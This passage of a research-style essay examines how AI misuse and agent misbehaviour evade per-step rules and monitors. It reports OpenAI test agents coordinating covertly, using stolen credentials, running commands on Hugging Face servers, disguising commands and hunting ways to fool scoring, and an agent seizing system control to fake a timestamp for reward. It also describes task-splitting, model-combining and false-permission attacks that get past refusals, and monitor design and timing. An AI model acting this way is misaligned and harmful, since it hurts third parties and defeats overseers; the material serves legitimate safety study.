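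A designer who can measure side effects must still decide whether to limit each step or the total. Suppose the limit per step is 1. An agent can take fifteen steps of 0.8, and each will pass, although the total is 12. If the designer instead limits the running total to 5, the agent has to stop at the seventh step. But thirty harmless steps of 0.2 add up to 6, so the same limit stops a harmless agent at its 26th step. Raising the limit to 7 would let all thirty through and still stop the first agent at its ninth step, but it would also stop an agent doing sixty harmless steps, which total 12 as well. The total measures how much an agent has done, which is a poor guide to danger unless the harmful steps are larger or more numerous than the harmless ones.

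A running total also penalizes the robot twice if it moves the vase and then puts it back. The designer could avoid this by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had never acted. But suppose the robot's job is to stop a leak. The floor would have flooded without the robot, so once it has earned its reward, it can reduce its penalty by letting the water back in. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. But it also gives every step a fresh starting point, so small changes can add up, as when Schelling's child wades a little deeper each time. The designer therefore still needs a running total.

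In practice, a designer usually subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward, which discourages a plan but doesn't forbid it. At a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the fifteen steps reduce the reward by 1.2. If the plan earns 10, a well-trained agent will still carry it out.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

All these limits apply to one agent, so if the limit on the total is 5, two agents can each stop at 4 and together reach 8. In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents showed how much groups of agents can achieve.

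OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into software through specified weaknesses. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

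Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and reject improperly obtained answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring.

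The agents built on one another's work. The agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then organised hundreds of others. When METR looked at 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that led back to the newer agent's assignments. On 10 July, another agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them. The next morning it found a way to extract files, and others copied the method. That afternoon, a different agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others.

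METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. It didn't test this by giving one agent the same amount of time, and it noted that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring during the period METR studied.

The attack included steps that were plainly forbidden on their own, such as using other people's credentials, uploading malicious data to another company's service and running commands on its servers. A category-level rule can name each of them. The agents often recognised that these steps were forbidden, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." When OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its products on some of the agents' records, the system flagged many of the dangerous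 actions. OpenAI hadn't applied these rules during the test, so the incident is poor evidence that rules on single steps can't work.

The message board began in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began to leave their own, using a login that OpenAI had given them. Asking another agent for a file is harmless, and so is answering. By late June, some agents had also taken over the system that held the notes, which was clearly forbidden. Staff who followed up an alert on 27 June found the message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the significance of the communication was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

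OpenAI's account of the training supports the case for constraining planners. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools couldn't set the time. It took control of parts of the computer that it wasn't supposed to touch, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. Farquhar and colleagues had warned that rewarding results would reinforce whatever led to them.

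It is less clear that MONA would have prevented the attack. An overseer who disapproved of the probing would have given it no reward, but ordinary training with a penalty for recognisable probing might have worked too. MONA removes an agent's incentive to prepare for its own later rewards, but many of these agents were helping others even though this left them somewhat worse off. OpenAI thinks they learned to help each other partly from training in which models work together through an official tool. The only MONA experiment with more than one agent, the auction, was inconclusive.

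### Naming the outcome and reading the plan

Defenders of category-level rules can reply that an overseer can forbid a result without understanding the method behind it. Someone who couldn't follow AlphaGo's plan could still see that Lee had lost. A company can likewise forbid any plan, however strange, that ends with money leaving its accounts or an agent holding access nobody gave it. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI told it whose they were.

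By then, the agents had run commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. A rule about outcomes comes too late if the first sign of the outcome is the harm itself. It also needs a measurement that the planner can't interfere with. The agent in the grid experiment blocked the camera, and the programming agent wrote its own tests. Some of the agents in the July incident learned to make one command look like another. METR found such fakes in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all of them small trials. Rules about outcomes are most useful when the overseer can describe an early warning, such as unexpected access, and check for it independently of the agent.

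Overseers can also use AI to help them read a plan. Understanding a plan is usually easier than inventing it, as the experts found with Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using AI assistance to widen the range of plans that human experts can understand, and MONA to keep the agent within that range. They expect that assistance will eventually fall behind.

To be useful to the overseer, an assistant has to explain why a plan will work, not just predict how well it will do. Suppose the overseer in the loan experiment asked a very accurate forecaster how well each rewritten application would do. The forecaster might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

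METR's investigation gives some idea of how well this works at present. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have the model GPT-5.6 Sol read records that were often millions of tokens long. They could not have done a similar investigation in that time without it. But the model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and described nonexistent differences between two datasets. Its summary of one incident, in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that it was deliberately misleading the investigators. A model this unreliable with records of a recognisable crime, written mostly in English, would be a poor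 guide to a plan that no human could check.

### Harm without a planner

Some large harms may occur without any plan. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity through smaller harms, which people usually class as ethical or social problems, if these accumulate past a critical threshold. She contrasts this with the decisive event that most writers imagine, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy and other key systems without any hostile AI or sudden advance, because present trends and incentives continue.

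*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. If a region has 1,000 firms with 100 employees each, and every firm replaces two employees a year with AI, 20,000 of the 100,000 jobs will be gone after ten years. Each replacement is an ordinary decision that anyone could understand. A MONA overseer would approve it, and a limit on one agent's side effects would barely affect it. Removing bad plans would not prevent these job losses, because none of the firms had a bad plan.

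The example assumes that nothing interrupts the trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If new firms hired the people who lost their jobs, or a government changed its tax rules in the fifth year, the total could stop well short of 20,000.

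Job losses can at least be counted, so a government can total them without knowing why each firm acted. *Dimensional Characterization* therefore places much of the remedy downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. But a government that wanted to cap the losses at 10,000 would have to restrict firms that had done nothing wrong, much as other researchers can use up a shared privacy budget before a newcomer has asked a question.

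## Do the pieces really look harmless, and does joining them help?

Splitting a plan helps a wrongdoer only if the pieces get past the rules and the joined results achieve something the wrongdoer couldn't have managed otherwise. A model may recognise what one of the pieces is for, or the answers may not fit together. Researchers have tested both conditions on AI systems, and security companies have published records of what attackers do.

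### Tasks designed to come apart

DecompBench, the test in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, has 253 tasks set in a simulated company with databases, shared files and a chat system. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm: data theft, destruction of data, tampering with audit records, financial crime, harassment, unauthorised access, tricking staff, and attacks through software that other people rely on. Financial crime and tampering with audit records make up nearly half of the tasks.

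The researchers sketched 101 plans by hand, marking which steps depended on which, and then filled in the sketches with specific databases, files and people. GPT-4o, a language model, divided each task into three to nine pieces, with instructions to keep the harmful aim out of every one. This produced 1,522 pieces.

Three guard models then judged each piece without seeing the whole task or the neighbouring pieces. On average, they labelled about 97 per cent of the pieces benign. A person who checked 150 pieces agreed with each guard at least 94 per cent of the time.

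The other 3 per cent amounts to about 46 pieces. Since a wrongdoer needs every piece to pass, a company that stopped a task at its first flagged piece would stop more than 3 per cent of the tasks. It would stop at most 46 of the 253 tasks, or 18 per cent, if each flagged piece came from a different task, so at least 82 per cent would still get through.

Seven agents attempted every task both whole and in pieces. When a task came in pieces, the researchers cleared the agent's memory after each piece, so only changes to the company's files and databases carried over. An attempt counted as a full success if it passed every check, such as whether a particular row had appeared in a database. It counted as a refusal if the agent declined even one piece.

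| Agent | Refused, whole (%) | Refused, split (%) | Full success, whole (%) | Full success, split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 | 6 | 0 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 9 | 0 | 64 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90 | 6 | 3 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 17 | 0 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 15 | 0 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

Six of the agents refused nearly all the tasks when given them whole, but few when the tasks were split. Their full success rates rose from under 3 per cent on whole tasks to between 43 and 68 per cent on split ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model, was the exception because it seldom refused anything.

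When an agent failed at a split task, it had usually tried and made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 3 to 32 per cent of failures, depending on the agent. For four of the seven agents, the most common mistake was giving a database or other service a faulty command. Others forged records that were not believable. In one task, the agent had to get information from three employees in turn, but misread a reply and passed on the wrong value, which made every later step useless. Splitting makes such errors harder to catch, because an agent that doesn't know what a value is for has little reason to doubt it.

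The newest and most capable agents did worse on split tasks than smaller models from the same developers. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. After reading the agents' records, the researchers attributed this to overthinking. But the larger models also refused more often, which accounts for about half of the gap between the OpenAI models and a third of the gap between the Claude models. Newer models may be getting somewhat better at spotting a suspicious piece.

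### Willingness without skill

If a model without safety training could do the whole tasks, a wrongdoer would have no reason to split them. The researchers tested this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks but completed none, and passed only 6 per cent of the individual checks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed slightly more, even though it refused 94 per cent of the tasks. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) likewise chose test tasks that strong models refuse and weak ones can't do.

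This control shows that the tasks require skill, but it was a small model from 2024, and wrongdoers can get better ones. Anyone can download Qwen3-Coder-30B, which completed 16 per cent of the whole tasks with its safety training in place. DecompBench didn't test a strong unrestricted model, so it can't show how much splitting the tasks would help someone who had one.

Qwen's results also suggest that splitting a task makes it easier to complete, as well as hiding its aim. When given whole tasks, Qwen completed 16 per cent of them, or about a fifth of those it didn't refuse. If splitting had only prevented refusals, and the refused tasks were no easier than the rest, its success rate should have risen to about 20 per cent. Instead it doubled to 32 per cent. Several small instructions are easier to follow than one large one, and GPT-4o had already done the planning. Some of the improvement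 in the other agents may have the same cause.

### When the model remembers

Clearing the agents' memory made things as easy as possible for the attacker. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can see the earlier steps. They put 75 real questions from a computer security forum to eight models, asking each question directly and also leading up to it in stages within one conversation, from a general explanation to a small demonstration.

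The models complied fully with 74.2 per cent of the direct requests but only 57.2 per cent of those that came in stages. Compliance fell for six of the eight models and rose for the other two. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54 per cent mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5 per cent of those that still complied. This suggests that the models were using the earlier messages.

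That is encouraging for the view that rules can be used to judge whole histories, but the test was easier than catching a careful wrongdoer. Each staged conversation included the original request, which revealed the aim, and someone splitting a task to deceive a model would leave that out. The models also became more cautious with harmless requests, answering 199 of 200 when asked directly but 180 when the same requests came in stages.

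A memory also helps only if it is genuine. In another test, Yang and colleagues preceded each of 50 ambiguous requests with a forged exchange in which the model appeared to have already agreed or refused to help. The models complied with 81.0 per cent of the requests after a forged agreement, 75.3 per cent with no history and 57.8 per cent after a forged refusal. A company can avoid this problem by keeping its own records rather than letting the model accept whatever history a user supplies.

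### Two models instead of one

A wrongdoer who has more than one model doesn't need every piece to look harmless. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) pointed out that many malicious tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but malicious part. A strong model with good safety training will do the difficult part, and a weak model with little safety training can do the malicious part. The company that runs the strong model never sees the malicious part.

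Jones and colleagues tested whether combining models helps, using 300 requests for a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a program without the flaw, and the weak one added it. With Claude 3 Opus as the strong model and Llama 2 70B as the weak one, the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time. By itself, Opus never succeeded and Llama succeeded 2 per cent of the time. When each model did both stages alone, Llama succeeded only 3 per cent of the time and Opus still never did, so the gain came from combining the models rather than from dividing the work.

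The size of the gain depended on the weak model. With Opus's help, Mistral 7B went from 24 to 50 per cent, but Mixtral 8x7B, which had done about as well alone, went only from 25 to 31. Llama 2 13B went from 0 to 4. GPT-4 judged all the programs. These models are now far out of date, but the same pattern has appeared with recent ones.

In a second method, Jones and colleagues had the weak model write all the harmless questions at once, then use the strong model's answers as examples. They expected a weak model to achieve more if it could keep consulting the strong one as it worked. Two years later, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built such a system, described in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026). They gave the whole task to an unrestricted weak model, which could consult a strong model whenever it got stuck. Each question opened a new session, so the strong model never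 received two questions together.

They wanted to measure *uplift*, which is how much more a wrongdoer achieves with a given AI system than without it. A success with the strong model's help doesn't prove uplift if the weak model could have succeeded alone. They therefore counted only tasks that met three conditions:

- the strong model could do the task when asked directly;
- it refused the task once the researchers added a policy against giving such help;
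- the weak model failed in up to three attempts, even with the same software and instructions that it would have when consulting.

The tests used 43 hacking-competition puzzles from CyBench and 43 BountyBench tasks, each of which requires a working attack on a known flaw in real software. The table shows how many of the qualifying tasks each weak model completed once it could consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

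| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The groups of tasks are small, and they differ between models because a better model has fewer tasks it can't do alone, so it helps to compare totals. The better Gemma model gained more from GPT-5.5's help. Of the 32 CyBench puzzles GPT-5.5 could solve, Gemma-4-31B solved 18 alone and 26 with help, while Gemma-4-12B solved 11 alone and 13 with help.

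### What a composer needs to be able to do

GPT-5.5 and Opus offered every weak model the same help, so the differences came from how well each model used it. Size doesn't explain the differences, because Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B are about equally large, but Muse gained nothing on BountyBench. How well a model did alone doesn't fully explain them either. Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B each completed 14 BountyBench tasks without help, but with GPT-5.5's help Gemma completed three more and Qwen none.

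Russinovich and colleagues compared Gemma-4-31B and Muse on one BountyBench task. Gemma asked three questions, each about the obstacle it had just met, and tested the answers on the software to find what to ask next. With Opus as its consultant, Muse failed all three of its attempts, asking 18 to 27 questions in each. It repeatedly asked Opus to read files that only Muse could open and went back to points Opus had already settled.

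Muse had access to the right knowledge but couldn't manage the work of a composer, which has to identify the missing piece, describe it without revealing the aim, and test the answer. In the 600-goal comparison, the composer stayed the same, and better answers were more useful to it. Here the composer mattered at least as much as the quality of the answers. Muse solved the same six CyBench puzzles whether it consulted GPT-5.5 or Opus.

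Software can now supply some of these skills, and Gemma-4-31B is small compared with the largest models that anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, more people will have one that can competently combine the pieces, although the same models will also be able to do more tasks without any help.

GPT-5.5 and Opus refused these tasks only because the researchers had added a strict policy. Without that policy, they completed the tasks when asked directly, so an attacker using the models as their companies offered them would not have needed a weak model or a composer. The results show that splitting can defeat a policy that blocks the whole task, but they are limited evidence about real safeguards.

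Russinovich and colleagues also ran a weapons-related test, in which a model marked written answers out of 100. The weak model averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with added software and instructions, and 83.1 when it could also consult a strong model. More than half of the improvement came from the software and instructions, without the strong model's help. The instructions included information about how the answers would be marked. A better mark also doesn't necessarily mean that a plan would work.

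### Splitting and lying in real attacks

Real attackers can also make a request look harmless by lying about it. A request to test the passwords on a server is ordinary maintenance if the user owns the server and part of a crime if they don't. A monitor that remembers every earlier step could still miss the attack, because those steps don't show who owns the server.

The best-known case involves both methods. In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

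The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses and extracting data, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic's investigators thought that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". But they also said that role-play was "the key" to persuading Claude to take part. The attackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences.

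The lie probably did more than the splitting to make the operation look harmless. Security firms break into their clients' systems with permission, so the lie could have explained the whole operation as well as its parts. Without the lie, some of the parts would have looked bad by themselves. In one example, Claude used stolen passwords to enter a database, copied the users' password records and created a hidden account for getting back in. Splitting may still have helped by preventing any one copy of Claude from noticing how far the operation went beyond a normal test.

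Outsiders couldn't check this, because Anthropic didn't publish the prompts. Within days of the report, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported several doubts. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no technical evidence defenders could use and that the techniques were already familiar. Anthropic replied that it had shared such evidence privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had to step in and which tasks AI had actually sped up.

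Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them. She suggested they wanted to be seen. If she is right, the campaign is a poor guide to how attackers would split a plan they were seriously trying to hide.

The campaign also needed someone skilled to put the steps together. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude. People had to build it, and they also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Klein thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

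A year later, attackers of every type the company investigated were working this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Some used software that anyone can download. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one group based in China, a lead agent divided the work among many others so they could work in parallel. Honest programmers divide work among agents for the same reason, so the fact that an attack came in pieces is weak evidence that someone split it to deceive a model.

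Some attackers used a false identity without having to tell Claude anything. One activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations using stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI service. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners, so a monitor that kept a separate history for each account would have treated two people's work as one plan.

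### What attackers' logs contain

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of logs that attackers had left on computers running AI programming assistants. These logs are better evidence than an AI company's summary because they contain the attackers' own requests.

Talos researchers found attackers who spread risky work over several sessions and files, the method named in the headline of Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*. But the researchers wrote that "most of the time it was a simple 'I'm allowed to do this,'" after which the model complied. Attackers often claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to report security flaws. Talos didn't count how often each method occurred or worked, so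 its study doesn't show how much splitting contributes overall.

The individual cases mostly involve lies. One man was sending test emails to millions of addresses to find out which were still in use. The model called this close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up with him, but it dropped its objection when he said they were former users of his website. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. Another attacker saved a note in the assistant's permanent memory that all targets were approved in advance, so he didn't need to repeat the lie in each session.

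Sometimes the attacker used neither method. When one model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, the attacker switched to a model without restrictions, which did the work.

In another case, the full conversation did reveal the plan, but too late. A user asked for a tool to test the defences of his home network, and the model built it. His later messages suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 television devices and wanted to use them to flood other people's systems with traffic. The model then objected repeatedly, but he already had the basic tool.

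The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a set of hacking tools that ran several campaigns over months, mostly against targets in South-East Asia. Its makers divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the full aim, and described the tasks in neutral terms. Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected, and attributed this mainly to the splitting. That is plausible, but nobody has tested whether the models would have refused the same operation if given it whole. Dividing the work also let the tools run without supervision, which would have been useful even if no model would have refused.

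The logs also support the laboratory findings about composers. Beginners could get a model to build something that more or less worked, but they couldn't repair or improve it. Experienced attackers built far more effective systems with the same kind of help.

Splitting is probably more common than any of these records suggest. Talos could study only attackers who had left their logs exposed, and Anthropic could report only those it had caught. An investigator who knows who owns a server can easily recognise a false claim to own it, but might read the ordinary questions left by a well-split plan without realising that they belong to an attack.

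### Lies told to someone else

OpenAI's June 2025 report on the misuse of its models includes a scheme involving fraudulent job applications. Such fraud shows how a plan can consist of harmless requests even if nobody has tried to disguise it. Suppose a man applying for remote programming jobs under a false name asks a model to fit a CV to an advertisement, improve a covering letter and suggest answers to interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests, and they also make them one at a time.

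The man doesn't have to split his plan to get past the model, because applying for a job already consists of separate tasks. He doesn't have to claim special permission either. He lies about who he is, but he only needs to deceive the employer. The model could do everything it should for an honest applicant and still help him commit fraud.

A category-level rule could forbid help with false identities, but it would catch him only if something in his requests showed that the identity was false. Asking for twenty CVs under twenty names would be a strong clue, and a monitor could count them. If he used one invented name consistently, his requests would look like anyone else's. The employer could more easily discover the fraud, since it can ask for identity documents and call his previous workplaces.

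### Pieces that don't look harmless

DecompBench shows what can happen when researchers choose tasks that divide easily and use a model to remove the signs of harm from every piece. For comparison, the researchers also gave three of the same agents 365 tasks from MT-AgentRisk, an earlier collection based on tests not designed for splitting. Splitting still worked, but less well. It lowered GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 46 to 24 per cent, compared with 88 to 6 per cent on DecompBench, and raised its success rate from 33 to 49 per cent, compared with 0 to 68 per cent on DecompBench.

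Real attackers can't choose their goals by how easily they divide into harmless-looking steps. A thief who wants the data in a particular database must eventually get into it, however innocently the preparations are described. The spies in Anthropic's report had to use stolen passwords, as did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To apply a rule against such break-ins fairly, a company needs to find out whether the system's owner has given permission. Some models in the Talos logs asked for written proof, but others accepted the user's word.

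The AI company would stop many of the recorded attacks if it checked permission. This wouldn't stop an attacker who used the company's model only for the harmless parts and entered the database by hand or with an unrestricted model, as in the experiments with two models. The AI company would then see a few technical questions, and the database's owner would see someone log in with a valid password.

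## Can the pieces be joined and recognised in time?

If a wrongdoer asks an AI model only a few technical questions, the company running it has little to act on. A plan that needs a model's help at every stage leaves a longer record, often with a single company, which could read the requests together and step in before the plan is complete. Several research groups have measured how well monitors do this.

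### How a monitor works

Schneider's security automaton follows a fixed rule and either allows a step or stops the program. Most monitors for AI systems are themselves language models, and they give a score for how suspicious something looks. Pramod and colleagues specify a monitor by three things:

- its *view*, the part of the record that it reads;
- its *cadence*, the points at which it gives a score;
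- its *scoring function*, which turns what it has read into a number.

The company then picks a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag at the first score that reaches it.

Suppose an agent writes an email asking staff to confirm their passwords, opens a new email account and sends the message from there. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can connect the new account with the email, but one that sees only the latest message has no reason to flag the account when it is opened. A monitor that scores only the agent's messages can't flag a user's request until the agent has responded to it. Two monitors that see the same messages and score at the same points can still give different scores if one rates the purpose of all the requests together and the other rates only what the agent is doing now.

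Monitoring a conversation as a whole takes more computation than scoring each message by itself. In a 100-message conversation, a monitor that scores messages separately reads 100 messages, while one that rereads everything so far each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050.

### False alarms and AUC

Lowering the threshold catches more misuse, but it also flags more innocent people. Suppose three harmful conversations get scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones get 6, 3 and 2. With a threshold of 7, the monitor flags two of the harmful conversations and none of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 4, it flags all three harmful conversations and one harmless one. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, rises from zero to 33 per cent.

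To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the *AUC*, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The example has nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless conversation. The harmful one scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 4 and the harmless one scores 6, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

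The AUC stays the same however rare misuse is, so a company can't use it to work out how many of its alarms will be false. It also doesn't show when the high score came.

### Remembering each user's most suspicious requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a company could detect a user who splits harmful questions into innocuous parts. The researchers needed questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to make existing multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects harder and more harmful, then filtered the results.

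| Condition for keeping a biology question | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 |
| Three strong models that were willing to answer all gave the same answer | 4,042 |
| A Claude model with safety training refused it | 1,227 |
| Weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

They also made 15 questions on computer security. They took agreement among the three strong models as a sign that an answer was right, so they could have missed a mistake that all three made.

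Splitting helped more against models that refused more often. GPT-5 got only 1 per cent of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 19 per cent. A weak model that consulted GPT-5 piece by piece reached 51 per cent, about twice what guessing would give. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65 per cent correctly when asked directly, and the best jailbreaks worked better on it than splitting did.

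To test detection, the researchers also took ordinary questions from the original set, which safety-trained models almost never refuse, and split them into pieces. They then had a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, distinguish pieces of harmful questions from pieces of ordinary ones. They repeated the task with jailbreak prompts and measured the AUC.

| Guard model | Pieces of split questions | Jailbreak prompts |
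|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on examples of the same attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The untrained guard did little better than guessing on the pieces, much like the guards that passed 97 per cent of the pieces in DecompBench. Even after training, it rated the harmless piece as more suspicious in about one comparison in four. The training examples came from the same attacking model as the test, which gave the defender an advantage a real company wouldn't have. But the comparison was also hard, because both sets of pieces came from questions about dangerous subjects. Telling them apart is harder than picking biology questions out of everyday traffic.

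A weak signal can become useful if a company collects enough of it. Suppose a guard flags 30 per cent of harmful pieces and 10 per cent of harmless ones. One flag is weak evidence about a user, but over 20 requests, someone who asks only for harmful pieces will get about six flags and an innocent user about two.

Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor on this idea. For each user, it keeps up to 30 of the prompts that looked most suspicious on their own, from any session. When a new prompt arrives, a model reads this list and decides whether the user is harmful. Judging users instead of single prompts raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller guard model. A record therefore helps a model much more if it can work out what the entries have in common.

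This defence makes more mistakes when harmful pieces make up a smaller share of a user's requests. It still performs better than a monitor that reads only the most recent requests, because old but suspicious prompts stay on the list. The list depends on harmful pieces looking at least slightly more suspicious than the rest. If someone split a task so well that the pieces looked like ordinary questions, the list would fill up with whatever prompts the guard happened to rate as suspicious.

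The users in this test were also simulated. The researchers gave each one up to 400 randomly chosen prompts, and a harmful user's history could include pieces of many different questions. So the test shows that a monitor can recognise someone who keeps asking about dangerous subjects, but not that it can work out one particular plan from its parts. The list works like a running total, which is better suited to catching an amount split into smaller portions than a plan split into steps with different functions.

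Brown and colleagues say that a defence succeeds if it flags an attacker before they can complete a harmful task. But they calculate AUC with each user's history as one case, regardless of when the flag came, so their figures don't measure this.

### Flagging a plan at the right moment

The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built at Oxford does measure timing. It contains about 6,200 records of conversations between a user, an agent and the agent's tools, and the team used it to compare 17 monitor set-ups. More than half of the records concern split tasks, including harmful tasks, harmless tasks with the same structure, and copies in which the agent refuses to continue. The others concern *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an email.

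Each harmful record has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful in itself and closes when it carries out the step that completes the goal. In the phishing example from the start, the record has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The agent drafts the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from 25 to 68. A flag at message 71 is too late, since nobody can recall the data. A flag at message 14 counts as too early, because the agent has only written a draft.

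Only the first flag counts, since in practice it would stop the agent, so a monitor can have an excellent AUC but poor timing. Suppose a harmful record has ten messages and its window covers messages 6 to 9. The monitor gives message 3 a score of 7 and message 8 a score of 9, and the threshold is 6. The AUC uses the highest score in each record, so this record counts as a 9 and looks like a clear success. But the monitor would have stopped the agent at message 3, before the agent did anything harmful.

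The table shows four of the set-ups on split tasks, all using Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, as the monitor. The third and fourth columns allow a false-positive rate of up to 10 per cent. The fourth uses the threshold that gave the best timing on the test records themselves. For the last column, the researchers fixed the threshold beforehand on separate harmless records, as a company would have to.

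| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC | Flagged at any point (%) | First flag in window, best threshold (%) | First flag in window, threshold fixed beforehand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.90 | 78 | 33 | 33 |
| Whole conversation; purpose of all the requests | 0.96 | 96 | 17 | 4 |
| Whole conversation; agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94 | 43 | 21 |
| Suspicious quotations picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93 | 50 | 38 |

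The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Reading the whole conversation helped a monitor detect that something was wrong. But with a threshold fixed beforehand, the monitor that read only the latest message timed its flags better than two of the three that had more context. Longer records may not help a monitor that doesn't track how suspicious signs build up.

Timing was a much smaller problem with prompt injection. The monitor that rated the agent's latest action raised its first flag within the window 95 per cent of the time, even though the window was typically only two messages long, compared with ten for split tasks. An injected instruction leads to one harmful action, with little before it to set off an early alarm, whereas a split plan has a long series of earlier steps that could.

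### Are early flags mistakes?

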